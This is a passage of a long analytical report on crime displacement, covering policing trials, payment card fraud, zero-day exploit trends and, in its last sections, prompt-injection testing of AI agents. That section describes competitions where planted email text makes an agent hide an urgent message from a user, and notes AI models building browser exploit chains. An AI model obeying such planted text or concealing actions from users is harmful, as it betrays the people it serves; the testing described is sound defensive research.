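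Displacement is also harder to detect when the neighbouring area is large. Ten extra burglaries are a noticeable 12.5% increase in an area that had 80, but in an area that had 2,000 they are a 0.5% increase, which nobody could distinguish from ordinary variation. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Assessing Displacement* warns that an evaluator who draws the neighbouring area too large may wrongly conclude that no crime moved.

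In a deprived neighbourhood of mostly rented homes in Lancashire, in the north of England, the police combined stricter enforcement with better lighting, fencing and activities for young people. Recorded crimes fell from 207 to 110 there and from 178 to 157 next door, while they rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* calculates that the project prevented about 131 crimes, about 104 in the neighbourhood itself and 27 next door. The guide gives a quotient of 0.411, but the quotient calculated from its own counts is 0.26. Both figures indicate diffusion.

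Neither number comes with a margin of error. Crime counts vary by chance, and if crimes happen independently, the standard deviation of a count is roughly its square root. In the invented burglary scheme, the four counts for the protected and neighbouring areas have a combined standard deviation of about 18 crimes, the square root of 100 + 60 + 80 + 90. A 95% margin is about twice that, or 36 either way, so the 30 burglaries apparently prevented might be due to chance. The 10 extra burglaries next door are even weaker evidence, and this calculation ignores chance variation in the control area.

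In *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, Wheeler (2018) writes that one can't calculate a confidence interval for the quotient. The quotient is unstable when crime in the protected area falls only slightly, because it then divides by a number close to zero. Wheeler's alternative adds and subtracts the changes instead of dividing them, so researchers can estimate how much of the result could be chance.

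The three areas can be types of crime instead of places. If a council gates alleys to stop burglars from entering homes at the back, an evaluator can treat burglaries through the front door as the neighbouring "area". If the worry is that offenders will change targets, the evaluator could use burglaries of shops instead. The comparison still needs a control group of crimes that the gates could not have affected.

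### What the reviews found

Bowers and Johnson applied the quotient to projects in the Reducing Burglary Initiative, a Home Office programme. In *The geographical movement of a crime* (2003), they report that where burglary fell, diffusion was more likely than displacement. Reviewers later examined whether this was true of crime prevention in general.

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention, which changes the settings where crimes occur through measures such as locks, lighting and cameras. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, so the review covered 574 observations. They found displacement in 26% of these and diffusion of benefits in 27%. For 13 studies they could calculate the overall effect, and where crime had moved, the increase elsewhere tended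 to be smaller than the decrease in the targeted area.

This is good evidence that blocked offenders do not always go somewhere else. It is weaker evidence that diffusion is common, because the two percentages are almost equal, which is roughly what we would expect if crime in neighbouring areas had mostly gone up and down by chance.

*Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed 44 studies of police work in small areas. Only 16 had crime counts for the policed area, a neighbouring area and a control area. Across these 16, crime fell significantly in the policed areas. The change in neighbouring areas leaned towards a diffusion of benefits, meaning that crime fell there too, but it was not statistically significant. Crime also fell in both the policed and neighbouring areas in most of the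 36 studies with usable counts, but many of these lacked a control, so a general decline in crime could have produced the same pattern.

Offenders may have moved beyond the areas these studies measured. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014) reviewed 43 studies of measures that covered larger areas and statistically combined the results of 20 of them. Crime fell significantly in the protected areas, and the review found no significant displacement or diffusion of benefits overall.

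A more recent review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, gives very different percentages. It found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tested for it (55%) and signs of diffusion in 30 of the 33 that tested for that (91%). CREST counted a whole study as positive if it contained any indication of displacement, whereas Guerette and Bowers counted each observation separately. CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but the two percentages come from different sets of studies. If researchers are more likely to report on diffusion when they have noticed some, the 91% figure is too high.

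### The Bogotá trial

Because of these findings, many governments believed by 2016 that they could concentrate police on a few streets without harming the rest. Bogotá's new mayor had promised to do this, and Blattman, Green and colleagues persuaded the city to test it by choosing streets by lottery. *Place-based interventions at scale* (2019) describes the trial, which covered 1,919 street segments, each a stretch of road between two junctions. For eight months, police patrolled 756 of them for about 169 minutes a day instead of the usual 92. The city also assigned 201 segments to receive better lighting and rubbish collection, including 75 of those with extra patrols.

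The police had crime records for every street in the city, so the researchers could look for displaced crime on tens of thousands of street segments within 250 metres of a treated one. Earlier studies of this kind had usually looked only one or two blocks away.

Even with a lottery, displacement is hard to measure in a crowded city. A central street is close to so many streets in the trial that it will almost always be near a treated one, whichever way the draw goes. Central streets also tend to have more crime, so in a simple comparison their ordinary crime would look like displaced crime. Blattman and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each street based on its chance of ending up in its group. They then repeated the lottery thousands of times on a computer to see what differences could arise by luck. Without these corrections, the estimated displacement would have been much larger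 and would have seemed far more certain.

| Reported crimes over eight months | Estimated change | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Treated streets | −101 | |
| Streets within 250 metres | +914 | |
| Net change, all crimes | +813 | −583 to +1,720 |
| Net change, property crimes | +990 | −167 to +1,769 |
| Net change, violent crimes | −177 | −786 to +250 |

Taken literally, these figures give a displacement quotient of about −9, meaning nine extra crimes nearby for each one prevented. Offenders who move a few streets away have no obvious reason to commit nine times as much crime, so much of the increase was probably due to chance or some other cause. The interval for the net change includes zero. The estimated effect of the patrols on neighbouring streets also changed to a small and very uncertain decrease when the researchers counted how many treated streets each segment had nearby,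 instead of recording only whether it had any.

The difference between property and violent crime is stronger evidence, but it isn't conclusive, because a gap as large as the one in the table would arise by chance about 7% of the time. Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief deterred by a patrol still needs money and can steal on another street, whereas a drunken fight that a patrol prevents may never happen. The mayor's office estimated that fights led to 81% of the city's murders in 2015.

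If that explanation is right, people who attack AI agents for money or data should behave more like Bogotá's thieves than its brawlers. The Bogotá patrols also resembled model hardening in that they did not lead to more arrests, so the people they deterred remained free to offend elsewhere. The police in Jersey City had removed many offenders from the streets, which may be one reason the two studies reached different results.

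Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) conclude in the published version of their paper that the trial rules out a fall in total crime of more than 2%. But even if the programme had ended all crime on the treated streets and displaced none, the city's total would have fallen by only 1.6%. Comparable untreated streets averaged 0.743 reported crimes over the eight months, so the 882 treated streets would have had about 655 without the programme, out of roughly 40,000 across the city. The trial therefore casts doubt on large benefits for neighbouring streets, but it can't show that the patrols merely moved crime around.

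The results were more encouraging on the 75 streets that received both extra patrols and city services, where reported crime fell by 57%. But these streets happened to have more crime at the start, and the fall is statistically significant only after adjusting for that difference.

### What these studies could have missed

The Bogotá estimate also shows how thinly displaced crime can spread. Over eight months, the extra patrols appeared to add about 0.017 crimes to each nearby street, or one crime for every 60 streets. Residents and most researchers would not notice a change that small, but it adds up to 872 crimes across 52,000 streets.

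Blattman and colleagues note that the typical study of concentrated policing has fewer than 30 treated places. In one earlier meta-analysis, eight of the 13 estimates for neighbouring areas had *p*-values below 0.001, while the much larger Bogotá trial produced none that low. They suspect that the smaller studies underestimated the role of chance. If so, the combined evidence could be consistent with large displacement as well as large diffusion, and a finding of "no significant displacement" may reflect the size of the studies more than the behaviour of offenders.

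Studies can also miss displacement over longer distances. The Bogotá researchers looked for effects up to 500 metres away and found no clear difference beyond 250 metres. They would not have detected displacement if a thief crossed the city to a richer district. If that thief went to one of the control streets, the patrols would have looked more effective than they were. Researchers studying online attacks would have to decide what counts as nearby before they could look for displacement.

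Most evaluations also follow offenders for less than two years, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Car thieves took about ten years to find practical ways around the immobiliser, so a two-year evaluation would have missed the change.

Researchers know much less about shifts to new methods, crimes or targets than about shifts to new places. Of the 38 studies in which CREST found displacement, 28 reported a change of place, three a change of method, two a change in the type of crime and one a change of target. Few studies check for the last three kinds, so the low counts don't show that they are rare. In one of the studies that found a change of method, pirates changed their tactics after ships and ports improved their protection. In the study that found a change of target, burglars turned to commercial premises after householders marked their property.

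CREST found only one study in which new offenders had appeared. After the port of Rotterdam improved its security, port employees from both companies and government agencies became involved in cocaine trafficking. They helped smugglers by bypassing checks or supplying information and access cards. Counting break-ins at Rotterdam or a neighboring port would not have revealed this, because smugglers with inside help no longer had to break in.

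## Chip payment cards and the rise of online card fraud

A change of method is easier to detect in payment card fraud than in street crime. When a customer disputes a payment, the bank can usually tell from its records whether someone used the card in a shop, at a cash machine or online. British banks have pooled figures on their losses by type of fraud since 1991. If thieves switch methods, these figures can show losses falling for one and rising for the other, but nobody collects comparable figures for AI incidents.

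A magnetic stripe holds the same data every time, so a thief with a cheap reader can copy it onto another card. A chip generates a new code for each payment, so a copied code is useless. In most countries the customer also enters a PIN, which makes a lost or stolen card harder to use.

The chip does not protect online purchases, because the shop asks only for details such as the card number and expiry date. British chip cards also kept a magnetic stripe so that they would work in places without chip terminals. This left thieves with two obvious alternatives: using stolen card numbers for remote payments (online, by phone or by post), or copying the stripe and using the counterfeit card abroad.

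### British losses before and after chip and PIN

British banks introduced chip and PIN between 2003 and 2006. The table combines industry figures from Electronic Payments International for 2004 to 2008, PYMNTS for 2010 and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) for 2025. The amounts are in millions of pounds and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Type of fraud | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2025 |
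|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote payments | 150.8 | 212.7 | 328.4 | 226.9 | 423.5 |
| Counterfeit cards | 129.7 | 98.6 | 169.8 | 47.6 | 4.7 |
| Lost or stolen cards | 114.4 | 68.5 | 54.1 | 44.4 | 109.8 |
| Cards stolen in the post | 72.9 | 15.4 | 10.2 | 8.4 | 2.8 |
| Accounts opened or taken over with stolen identities | 36.9 | 31.9 | 47.4 | 38.1 | 54.0 |
| Total | 504.8 | 427.0 | 609.9 | 365.4 | 594.9 |

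Losses on cards that thieves had stolen, found or intercepted in the post fell by £123 million between 2004 and 2008. Over the same period, losses from remote fraud rose by £178 million and those from counterfeit fraud by £40 million. At face value, these figures suggest that thieves more than made up for what chip and PIN had cost them.

Chips did reduce fraud where terminals could read them. Ardizzi (2012), in *The Impact of the Microchip on the Card Frauds*, followed more than 100 Italian banks as they replaced magnetic stripe cards. Fraud losses, as a share of shop spending and cash machine withdrawals, were significantly lower where the cards had chips. The study covered only face-to-face payments and cash machines, so it can't show whether thieves moved online.

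### Counterfeit cards abroad

Fraud abroad on British cards rose from £92.5 million in 2004, according to Finextra's *Overseas fraud on UK plastic cards hits five year low*, to about £230 million in 2008. The 2008 figure is calculated from Finextra's *UK card fraud plummets*, which reports a 47% fall to £122.7 million in 2009. Growing use of cards abroad is unlikely to explain such a large rise, because fraud abroad fell by a third between 2001 and 2004 while British cardholders were using their cards there more.

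The countries where the fraud took place also fit the displacement explanation. King (2012), in *Chip-and-PIN*, a review for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, reports that losses from fraud abroad on British cards began to fall in 2009 as other countries, especially in Europe, adopted chips. By 2010 no European country was among the top five for these losses. The United States, which still relied on the magnetic stripe, accounted for 23% of them, up from 14% in 2005.

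Some of the rise in counterfeiting may have come from a new opportunity that chip and PIN created, rather than from displacement. Anderson and Murdoch (2014) point out that British customers had previously signed for purchases in shops and used their PINs only at cash machines. Once shops began to ask for PINs, criminals who tampered with a shop's terminal could collect both the card data and the PIN, which was enough to make a counterfeit card and withdraw cash.

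### Did online fraud grow faster than online shopping?

Online shopping was growing quickly before chip and PIN arrived, so remote fraud would probably have increased anyway. Using data from the British payments association, MPA's *2008 fraud figures announced by APACS* reports that remote fraud rose by 243% between 2001 and 2008. Over the same years, online spending rose by 524%, from £6.6 billion to £41.2 billion. Remote fraud per pound spent online therefore fell by about 45%, and this measure shows no sign of displacement.

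However, the two figures don't cover the same payments. The fraud figure includes phone and mail orders, while the spending figure covers only online shopping, which was growing from a small base. If people spent a constant amount of more than about £7.6 billion a year by phone and post, total remote spending grew by less than 243%, and the rate of remote fraud rose instead of falling. The comparison also starts three years before most people had chip cards, so the rate could have risen after 2004 even if it fell over the whole period.

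Even a falling rate would not rule out displacement, because the rate might have fallen further without chip and PIN. Fraud across all British card spending fell from 14p per £100 in 2004 to 12p in 2008 and 5.7p in 2025, although the total loss was higher in 2025 than in 2004. But the rate was falling long before chips, and Levi and Handley (2002) found that it more than halved between 1991 and 2000, despite rising in the last two years of that period.

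The French figures fit the displacement explanation better. France had used an earlier kind of chip card since the 1980s and moved to the international standard between 2003 and 2006. King reports that remote fraud on French cards then grew faster than remote spending, and that remote fraud's share of all card fraud rose from 25% in 2006 to almost 54% in 2009. By then the fraud rate was 0.01% for face-to-face payments within France, 0.26% for domestic remote payments and 1.35% for remote payments across borders.

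### The American change of 2015

In the United States, the card networks encouraged shops to adopt chip terminals by changing who paid for fraud. From October 2015, if someone used a counterfeit copy of a chip card at a shop without a chip terminal, the shop generally had to cover the loss. Previously, the bank that issued the card had covered it.

The next table uses a survey of card networks reported in the Federal Reserve study *Changes in U.S. Payments Fraud from 2012 to 2016* (Gerdes, Greene and Liu, 2018). The 2015 rate for remote payments is calculated from the other figures.

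| | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of in-person spending authenticated by chip | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| In-person fraud | $3.68 billion | $2.91 billion |
| In-person fraud per $10,000 spent | $12.17 | $9.34 |
| Remote fraud | $3.40 billion | $4.57 billion |
| Remote fraud per $10,000 spent | about $15.40 | $18.71 |
| All card fraud per $10,000 spent | $13.55 | $13.46 |

Here the fraud and spending figures cover the same payments. Remote spending grew by about 11%, which at the 2015 fraud rate would have added roughly $0.37 billion to remote fraud. Remote fraud rose by $1.17 billion, so growth in spending doesn't explain $0.80 billion of the increase. In-person fraud was about $0.88 billion lower than it would have been at its 2015 rate. If all the unexplained increase was displacement, about nine tenths of the fraud prevented in person reappeared in remote payments, a displacement quotient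 of about −0.9.

That is probably an overestimate, because remote fraud rates were already rising. Between 2012 and 2015, when few Americans were paying by chip, the remote fraud rate for debit cards rose by $6.44 per $10,000, or a little over $2 a year, according to Gerdes and colleagues' separate survey of banks. The rate for all cards rose by about $3.30 between 2015 and 2016, so a large part of that increase might have occurred without the new terminals. In-person rates had been rising too, so chips may also have prevented more than $0.88 billion.

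In American Banker's *Common knowledge was wrong*, the card networks denied that chips had caused the rise in online fraud. Mark Horwedel, who ran a merchants' group, replied that online shopping had grown but that remote payments were also the easiest remaining target. The Federal Reserve's figures are consistent with his view that both factors contributed.

Later figures show that a chip offers less protection if terminals still accept the magnetic stripe. Fumiko Hayashi, an economist at the Kansas City Fed, estimated fraud on debit payments through networks such as Visa and Mastercard. Counterfeit fraud fell from $9.00 per $10,000 of in-person spending in 2015 to $6.60 in 2017, but had risen to $9.10 by 2021. In Australia and France the rate was about 10 cents. Hayashi suggests that criminals were copying stripes onto cards with damaged chips, because some terminals read the stripe instead.

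Fraud on lost or stolen cards nearly tripled on the same networks, from $1.60 to $4.50 per $10,000. These networks had adopted chips without requiring a PIN, and in 2018 they stopped requiring a signature too. Thieves therefore didn't need to go online or abroad to avoid the new protection.

### When banks made online payments harder to abuse

British remote fraud fell by 31% between 2008 and 2010. The industry credited a system that asked online shoppers for a password, which the bank checked. *UK bank fraud up by 11% in 2012*, a post on the Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, raises the possibility that recorded fraud fell because some losses were no longer counted. Banks had changed their terms at about the same time to make customers liable for payments approved with the password, and the industry's figures left out losses that a bank refused to refund.

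European law later required strong customer authentication for many online payments. The customer has to provide two forms of proof, such as a password and a one-time passcode sent to their phone. Cologgi (2023), in *The security of retail payment instruments*, estimated from Italian banks' and other payment companies' fraud reports for 2019 to 2021 that this check reduced the risk of fraud by 60% for remote card payments and by 80% for electronic money. Cologgi also found that payments exempt from the check were relatively safe, so fraudsters do not seem to have exploited the exemptions much.

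In Britain, losses to remote fraud fell from £506 million in 2018 to £361 million in 2023. Which?'s *Fraudsters stole £1.17bn from victims in 2023* attributes the recent declines in card fraud to the introduction of strong authentication over the previous two years, although remote fraud had started falling before that. Losses to remote fraud then rose to £424 million in 2025, and the number of cases rose by half in two years, to 3.2 million.

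UK Finance, the banks' trade body, says that criminals now trick customers into revealing their passcodes. They use the codes to make single purchases or to add the victim's card to a digital wallet on their own phone. The average loss per remote fraud case fell from £300 in 2016 to £132 in 2025, so criminals had to deceive more people to steal the same amount. UK Finance attributes the fall partly to the additional checks. Total card fraud per £100 spent was almost the same in 2025 as in 2023, so growth in card use could account for much of the recent increase in losses.

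### Scams in which the victim makes the payment

A bank can correctly confirm a customer's identity and still send money to a criminal if a fraudster has persuaded the customer to make the transfer. British losses to these scams rose from £421 million in 2020, the first year with comparable data, to £576 million in 2025. Over the same period, losses to fraud that the account holder had not authorised fell from £784 million to £703 million.

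The timing only partly fits the apparent displacement from remote card fraud to scams. Between 2020 and 2023, remote card fraud fell by £92 million and scam losses rose by £39 million. Over the next two years, both increased. If fraudsters were simply giving up card fraud for scams, remote card fraud should have kept falling. The scams also rely on social media adverts and false relationships, which may attract different offenders.

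The shift is clearer among the scams themselves. In some, a fraudster diverts a payment meant for someone else, for example by posing as the victim's solicitor and sending new account details. Banks can interrupt these by checking whether the name on the account matches the intended recipient. Losses to such scams fell from more than £210 million in 2020 to £139 million in 2025.

The name check is much less useful when the victim already trusts the fraudster, as in a fake investment or romance. Losses to these scams more than doubled, to £437 million. Even if every fraudster who could no longer divert payments had switched to them, that would explain less than half of the growth. Some of the 2025 losses also came from investment and romance scams that began years earlier, because victims can take a long time to realise what has happened.

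### Who pays for fraud, and who can prevent it

The company that can prevent a fraud is not always the one that loses money from it. In Britain, shops had to buy most of the equipment for chip and PIN, but the banks stood to gain most from lower fraud. From 2005 the card networks therefore made shops without chip terminals liable for fraud that a chip terminal could have prevented, and they later did the same in the United States.

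Light Blue Touchpaper suggests that the same incentives explain why remote payments received less investment, even though they accounted for most card fraud. Banks bore much of the loss from fraud in shops, and the industry spent between £1 billion and £2 billion on chip and PIN. Losses from remote fraud fell mainly on many separate merchants, none of which could easily change the payment system.

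A change in liability can also reduce one company's losses without reducing fraud. On the American debit networks where counterfeiting returned, issuing banks lost less to in-person fraud per dollar spent in 2021 than in 2015, although the overall fraud rate had risen. In 2021 merchants lost $7.90 per $10,000 spent, while the banks lost $4.30 and cardholders lost $2.50. Hayashi could not explain why cardholders' losses had increased even though the rules protecting them had not changed.

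Since October 2024, British payment companies have had to reimburse most victims of scams involving domestic transfers, which gives them a stronger reason to stop suspicious payments. UK Finance wants technology and telephone companies to share the cost, because two thirds of scam cases begin online and another 17% by phone or text. Its members would benefit financially, but they also have little control over the adverts and messages that fraudsters use to find victims.

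## Hardened browsers and phones, and attacks on business network equipment

Google's yearly count of zero-days is software security's closest equivalent to the banks' fraud figures. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before the software's maker has released a fix. Since 2021, the count has fallen for browsers and risen for business products such as firewalls and remote-access gateways. Attackers may have moved from browsers to business products, but there are several other possible explanations.

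### How browsers and phones became harder to attack

Most web pages contain code written by strangers, so a browser runs that code in a sandbox, a separate process with very few permissions. To install spyware, an attacker who takes over this process still needs a second flaw to escape the sandbox, and often a third to control the operating system. Researchers call such a series an exploit chain. *We're All in this Together*, Google's review of 2023 (Stone, Semrau and Sadowski, 2024), reports that four chains attackers used against iPhones that year contained 12 flaws in total.

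Other protections make individual flaws harder to exploit. Many serious flaws are memory errors, such as "use-after-free", in which a program keeps using memory it has already released and an attacker may have filled with other data. Newer languages such as Rust prevent most of these errors, but browsers still contain a lot of older code. In 2022 Google announced MiraclePtr, which protects Chrome's existing code against use-after-free errors. At the time, these made up about half of Chrome's known exploitable flaws. None of the eight Chrome zero-days recorded in 2023 was a use-after-free error. Apple's optional Lockdown Mode would have stopped most of the iPhone exploit chains Google knew of that year.

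Faster updates also help, but only for people who receive them. In October 2022 the chip designer ARM fixed a flaw in its graphics chip software. Google found attackers using the flaw a month later, but Android did not include the fix until April 2023, according to Google's *The Ups and Downs of 0-days* (2023). Attackers did not need a secret flaw while a published one still worked. *Russian hackers target iOS and Android users with n-day exploits* (Markovic, 2026) describes a recent example in which Russian state hackers used flaws with available fixes against phones that had not been updated. The hackers could choose older, unprotected targets, as London's car thieves could in the 1970s.

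### What an exploit costs

Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments, and some publish their prices. In 2015 the broker Zerodium offered up to $80,000 for a Chrome exploit that included a sandbox escape and up to $100,000 for an Android exploit, SecurityWeek reported. By April 2024 a competitor, Crowdfense, was offering up to $3 million for Chrome exploits, $5 million for Android and $7 million for iPhones, according to 9to5Mac. Crowdfense's top price for Chrome was almost 40 times what Zerodium had offered in 2015.

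Hardening probably explains part of that increase, but the figures are maximum offers from two different companies. Prices also depend on how many governments want to buy exploits and how many exploits are available. SecurityWeek once reported that iPhone exploit prices had fallen because researchers had found so many flaws.

AI may now be making chains easier to build. The security company XBOW used a publicly available OpenAI model to build one from three Chrome flaws in six days, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026). An unreleased Anthropic model built five working chains in laboratory tests, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws Into Working Chrome, Safari, Windows* (2026). Software makers have fixed the flaws in both cases. But if attackers can do the same, the need for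 several flaws will protect browsers and phones less than it used to.

### Google's counts from 2021 to 2025

The table combines Google's reviews with SOCRadar's *Google's 2024 Zero-Day Report* (2025). *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) is the latest of Google's reviews. "End-user products" include browsers, phones and desktop operating systems such as Windows, even though businesses use them too.

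| Year | All zero-days | End-user products | Business products | Business share | Browsers | Phones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 106 | 81 | 25 | 24% | 26 | no comparable figure |
| 2022 | 62 | 40 | 22 | 35% | 15 | 7 |
| 2023 | 97 | 61 | 36 | 37% | 17 | 17 |
| 2024 | 78 | 42 | 36 | 46% | 11 | 9 |
| 2025 | 90 | 47 | 43 | 48% | fewer than 9 | 15 |

Google revises these numbers as it learns of older attacks, so differences of two or three mean little. The browser counts for 2021 and 2022 also come from an earlier dataset, which recorded only 69 zero-days in total for 2021 and 41 for 2022. The totals rose after Google bought Mandiant, a company that investigates break-ins, and added its records. Mandiant's clients are organisations, so its records probably added more flaws in business products than in browsers. Comparing the browsers' share in 2021 and 2025 would therefore be misleading.

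The fall in browser zero-days may already be over. By 4 September 2026, Google had fixed six Chrome zero-days exploited that year (Underhill, 2026, *Google’s Chrome Update Patches Sixth Zero-Day Exploited in 2026*). Five days later, Markovic (2026) reported another in *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)*. That makes at least seven in Chrome alone, compared with at most eight in all browsers in 2025.

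The number of exploited phone flaws shows no clear downward trend. Charrier and colleagues think the count rose in 2025 partly because attackers needed longer chains of flaws and partly because researchers recovered more of each chain. A single attack on a phone can add three or more flaws to the count. Attacks on business network equipment generally need only one, as Google's analysts explain in SecurityWeek's *Google Tracked 75 Zero-Days in 2024*. Counting flaws instead of attacks therefore overstates how often phones are targeted.

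### Did the same attackers change targets?

The count of business zero-days has not risen in any year when the end-user count fell. We would expect it to if attackers were abandoning end-user products for business ones. Both counts fell in 2022, and both rose in 2023 and 2025. In 2024 the end-user count fell by 19, but the business count stayed at 36. The business share rose in 2022 and 2024 only because there were fewer end-user zero-days.

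The result also depends heavily on the starting year. Between 2021, a record year, and 2025, end-user zero-days fell by 34 and business zero-days rose by 18, which could suggest that about half the blocked activity moved to business targets. Between 2022 and 2025, both counts rose, so there was no fall in end-user zero-days that displacement could have offset.

These comparisons can't rule out displacement, because there are only five yearly totals and anything that raised both counts, such as better detection, could hide a shift of attacks from one target to the other. Evidence about who carried out the attacks is more useful, because it can show whether particular groups changed targets.

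Companies that sell spyware to governments have kept targeting phones and browsers. Stone and colleagues linked them to 24 zero-days in 2023, all in those products. The Record reports that in 2025 they accounted for 18 of the 42 zero-days Google could attribute, and Charrier and colleagues describe them finding new ways around phone protections. Their customers want a particular person's messages and location, which they can't usually get by breaking into a company's firewall, so firewalls are a poor substitute for phones.

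Chinese state groups, by contrast, have concentrated on business network equipment. Google linked them to seven zero-days in 2022, 12 in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025. These numbers are too irregular to explain the steadier growth in the business count. Cybersecurity Dive notes that these groups have long had detailed knowledge of vulnerable devices, so many of them probably began targeting this equipment for reasons other than browsers becoming harder to attack.

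FIN11, a criminal group that steals data for extortion, was likewise exploiting business file-transfer software in late 2020, before Google announced MiraclePtr. Stone and colleagues point out that such software gives criminals direct access to sensitive data, so they don't have to move through the rest of a company's network.

Some groups may still have switched from one type of product to another. Stone and colleagues report that attackers in general had come to rely less on exploits delivered through browsers and documents. Google also could not attribute 48 of the 90 zero-days in 2025, and its published totals don't track individual groups across product types.

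### Moves within the same device

There is better evidence that attackers moved between parts of the same device. In 2019 more than half of the zero-days in Windows were in one component, Win32k. Microsoft then restricted access to it, and by 2023 attackers were exploiting a wide variety of other components. Stone and colleagues attribute the change to Microsoft's work.

Something similar happened with browser sandboxes. Charrier and colleagues found that all the sandbox escapes discovered in 2025 exploited the underlying operating system or hardware, such as graphics software, and not the browser's general sandbox code. These attacks still start in the browser, but some of the flaws they use count towards other products' totals. Operating system zero-days, including those in phones, rose from 31 in 2024 to 39 in 2025. Part of the apparent decline in attacks on browsers may therefore be due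 to attackers finding the second and third flaws they need in other products.

Other attackers settled for less access. Some sent malicious images to Samsung phones, apparently over WhatsApp, to exploit a flaw in a service that scanned pictures outside any sandbox. That one flaw gave them access to all the photos and videos on the phone, but not to everything else. Google has not confirmed that the flaw was a zero-day. Still, the case shows that an attacker can get valuable data without a full exploit chain, and a count of complete phone takeovers would not include such attacks.

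### More targets, or more detection?

Business products may also have become a larger target. Zero-days affected products from four business software and equipment makers in 2019 and from 21 in 2023. Google does not divide its counts by the number of products or devices in use, so we can't tell whether the risk to each one has increased. Online card fraud is hard to interpret for the same reason, since it grew alongside online shopping.

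The number of flaws is also a poor guide to the number of victims. In 2025 criminals used one or two flaws in Oracle's business software to steal data from many organisations, while a spyware customer might use three flaws to watch one person.

In 2026 attackers have also made heavy use of flaws that were already public. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports 141 exploited flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google's researchers attribute the increase to faster attacks on disclosed flaws rather than to a surge in new zero-days. One group was exploiting a serious flaw in BeyondTrust software within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within a week. Edge and security equipment, such as the routers and firewalls between a company's network and the internet, accounted for 14% of the exploited flaws. If zero-days fell, the reason could therefore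 simply be that attackers had found public flaws quicker to use.

Detection could distort the comparison in either direction. Most edge devices can't run the monitoring software that companies install on laptops and servers, so Charrier and colleagues think their count of 14 edge-device zero-days in 2025 is too low. But they also think attackers have become better at hiding browser exploits. For example, if attackers exploited 20 browser flaws every year, and researchers found 85% of them one year and 40% two years later, the recorded number would fall from 17 to 8 even though the real number hadn't changed.

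Some attacks on phones are especially hard to find because the victim doesn't have to click on anything. Google wrote in its review of 2022 that attackers had been moving from browsers to these "zero-click" attacks, and that it knew of several attackers using them. This may well be the most direct case of displacement in Google's reviews, but nobody had publicly disclosed a zero-click attack from that year, so outsiders can't check it against the counts.

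### What Google's analysts conclude

Google's analysts think hardening has redirected some attackers. In their review of 2022, they wrote that new browser defences were probably pushing attackers towards other parts of the device. A year later they predicted that successful defences would lead attackers to target a wider range of products. In 2025 they took the low number of browser attacks detected as a sign that hardening works, but warned that the number might be low partly because attackers were hiding their attacks better.

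Google makes Chrome and Android, so it has an interest in showing that its protections work. However, its analysts also give reasons for attacking business equipment that are unrelated to browsers. These devices connect to large parts of an organisation's network, and attackers can often exploit basic mistakes, such as failing to check whether a user has permission to do something. The devices would be attractive targets even if browsers had never improved.

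An AI agent's gateway appeals to attackers for much the same reasons, because it holds access keys and may be monitored less than an employee's laptop. Training the AI model to resist planted text makes planting text less attractive, but doesn't change what attackers gain from attacking the gateway. If attacks on gateways increase as models become more robust, attackers may have switched from planting text, or they may have wanted the keys all along and now have more gateways to choose from.

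## How much harder frontier models became to hijack, 2025–2026

Attackers have more reason to break into gateways if planted text rarely works. Tests published between November 2025 and September 2026 suggest that the leading models became much harder to hijack with attacks written for earlier models. But in one of the September tests, an automated attacker that had practised on the same tasks hijacked three of the four models in most of its attempts.

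Most of the detailed figures concern Claude, Anthropic's family of models. The family includes Haiku, a budget model, along with Sonnet, Opus and Fable. Fable is the most capable version on general sale, and Mythos is the same model with fewer restrictions, for vetted customers. With each major release, Anthropic publishes a system card, a document that includes safety test results.

### How the tests work

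Many of these results come from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public competitions in hijacking AI agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Each of the competition's 41 scenarios gives the agent an ordinary task, marks a place where the attacker can insert text, and sets a harmful action as the goal. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a marketing email in the inbox and has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

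In most scenarios the attacker also had to keep the user from noticing. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a second judge scored whether the agent's final reply showed any sign of the attack. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These attackers knew more than most real ones would. They could read the conversation up to the point where their text appeared, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and saw the result at once. But they could not continue the attack after the agent replied. Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to single-step attacks of this kind, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

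Gray Swan then takes the attacks that worked on several models, runs them against newer models, and calculates the probability that an attacker succeeds within one, ten or fifteen attempts. This benchmark is called Indirect Prompt Injection, or IPI. It favours new models, because participants wrote the attacks while testing older ones. Models attacked in a competition usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, so Anthropic now leaves them out of its comparisons.

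### Results from November 2025 to September 2026

The table's figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the July figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, and the September figures from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1. All the Claude models ran without the filters that Anthropic normally adds against prompt injection.

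| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
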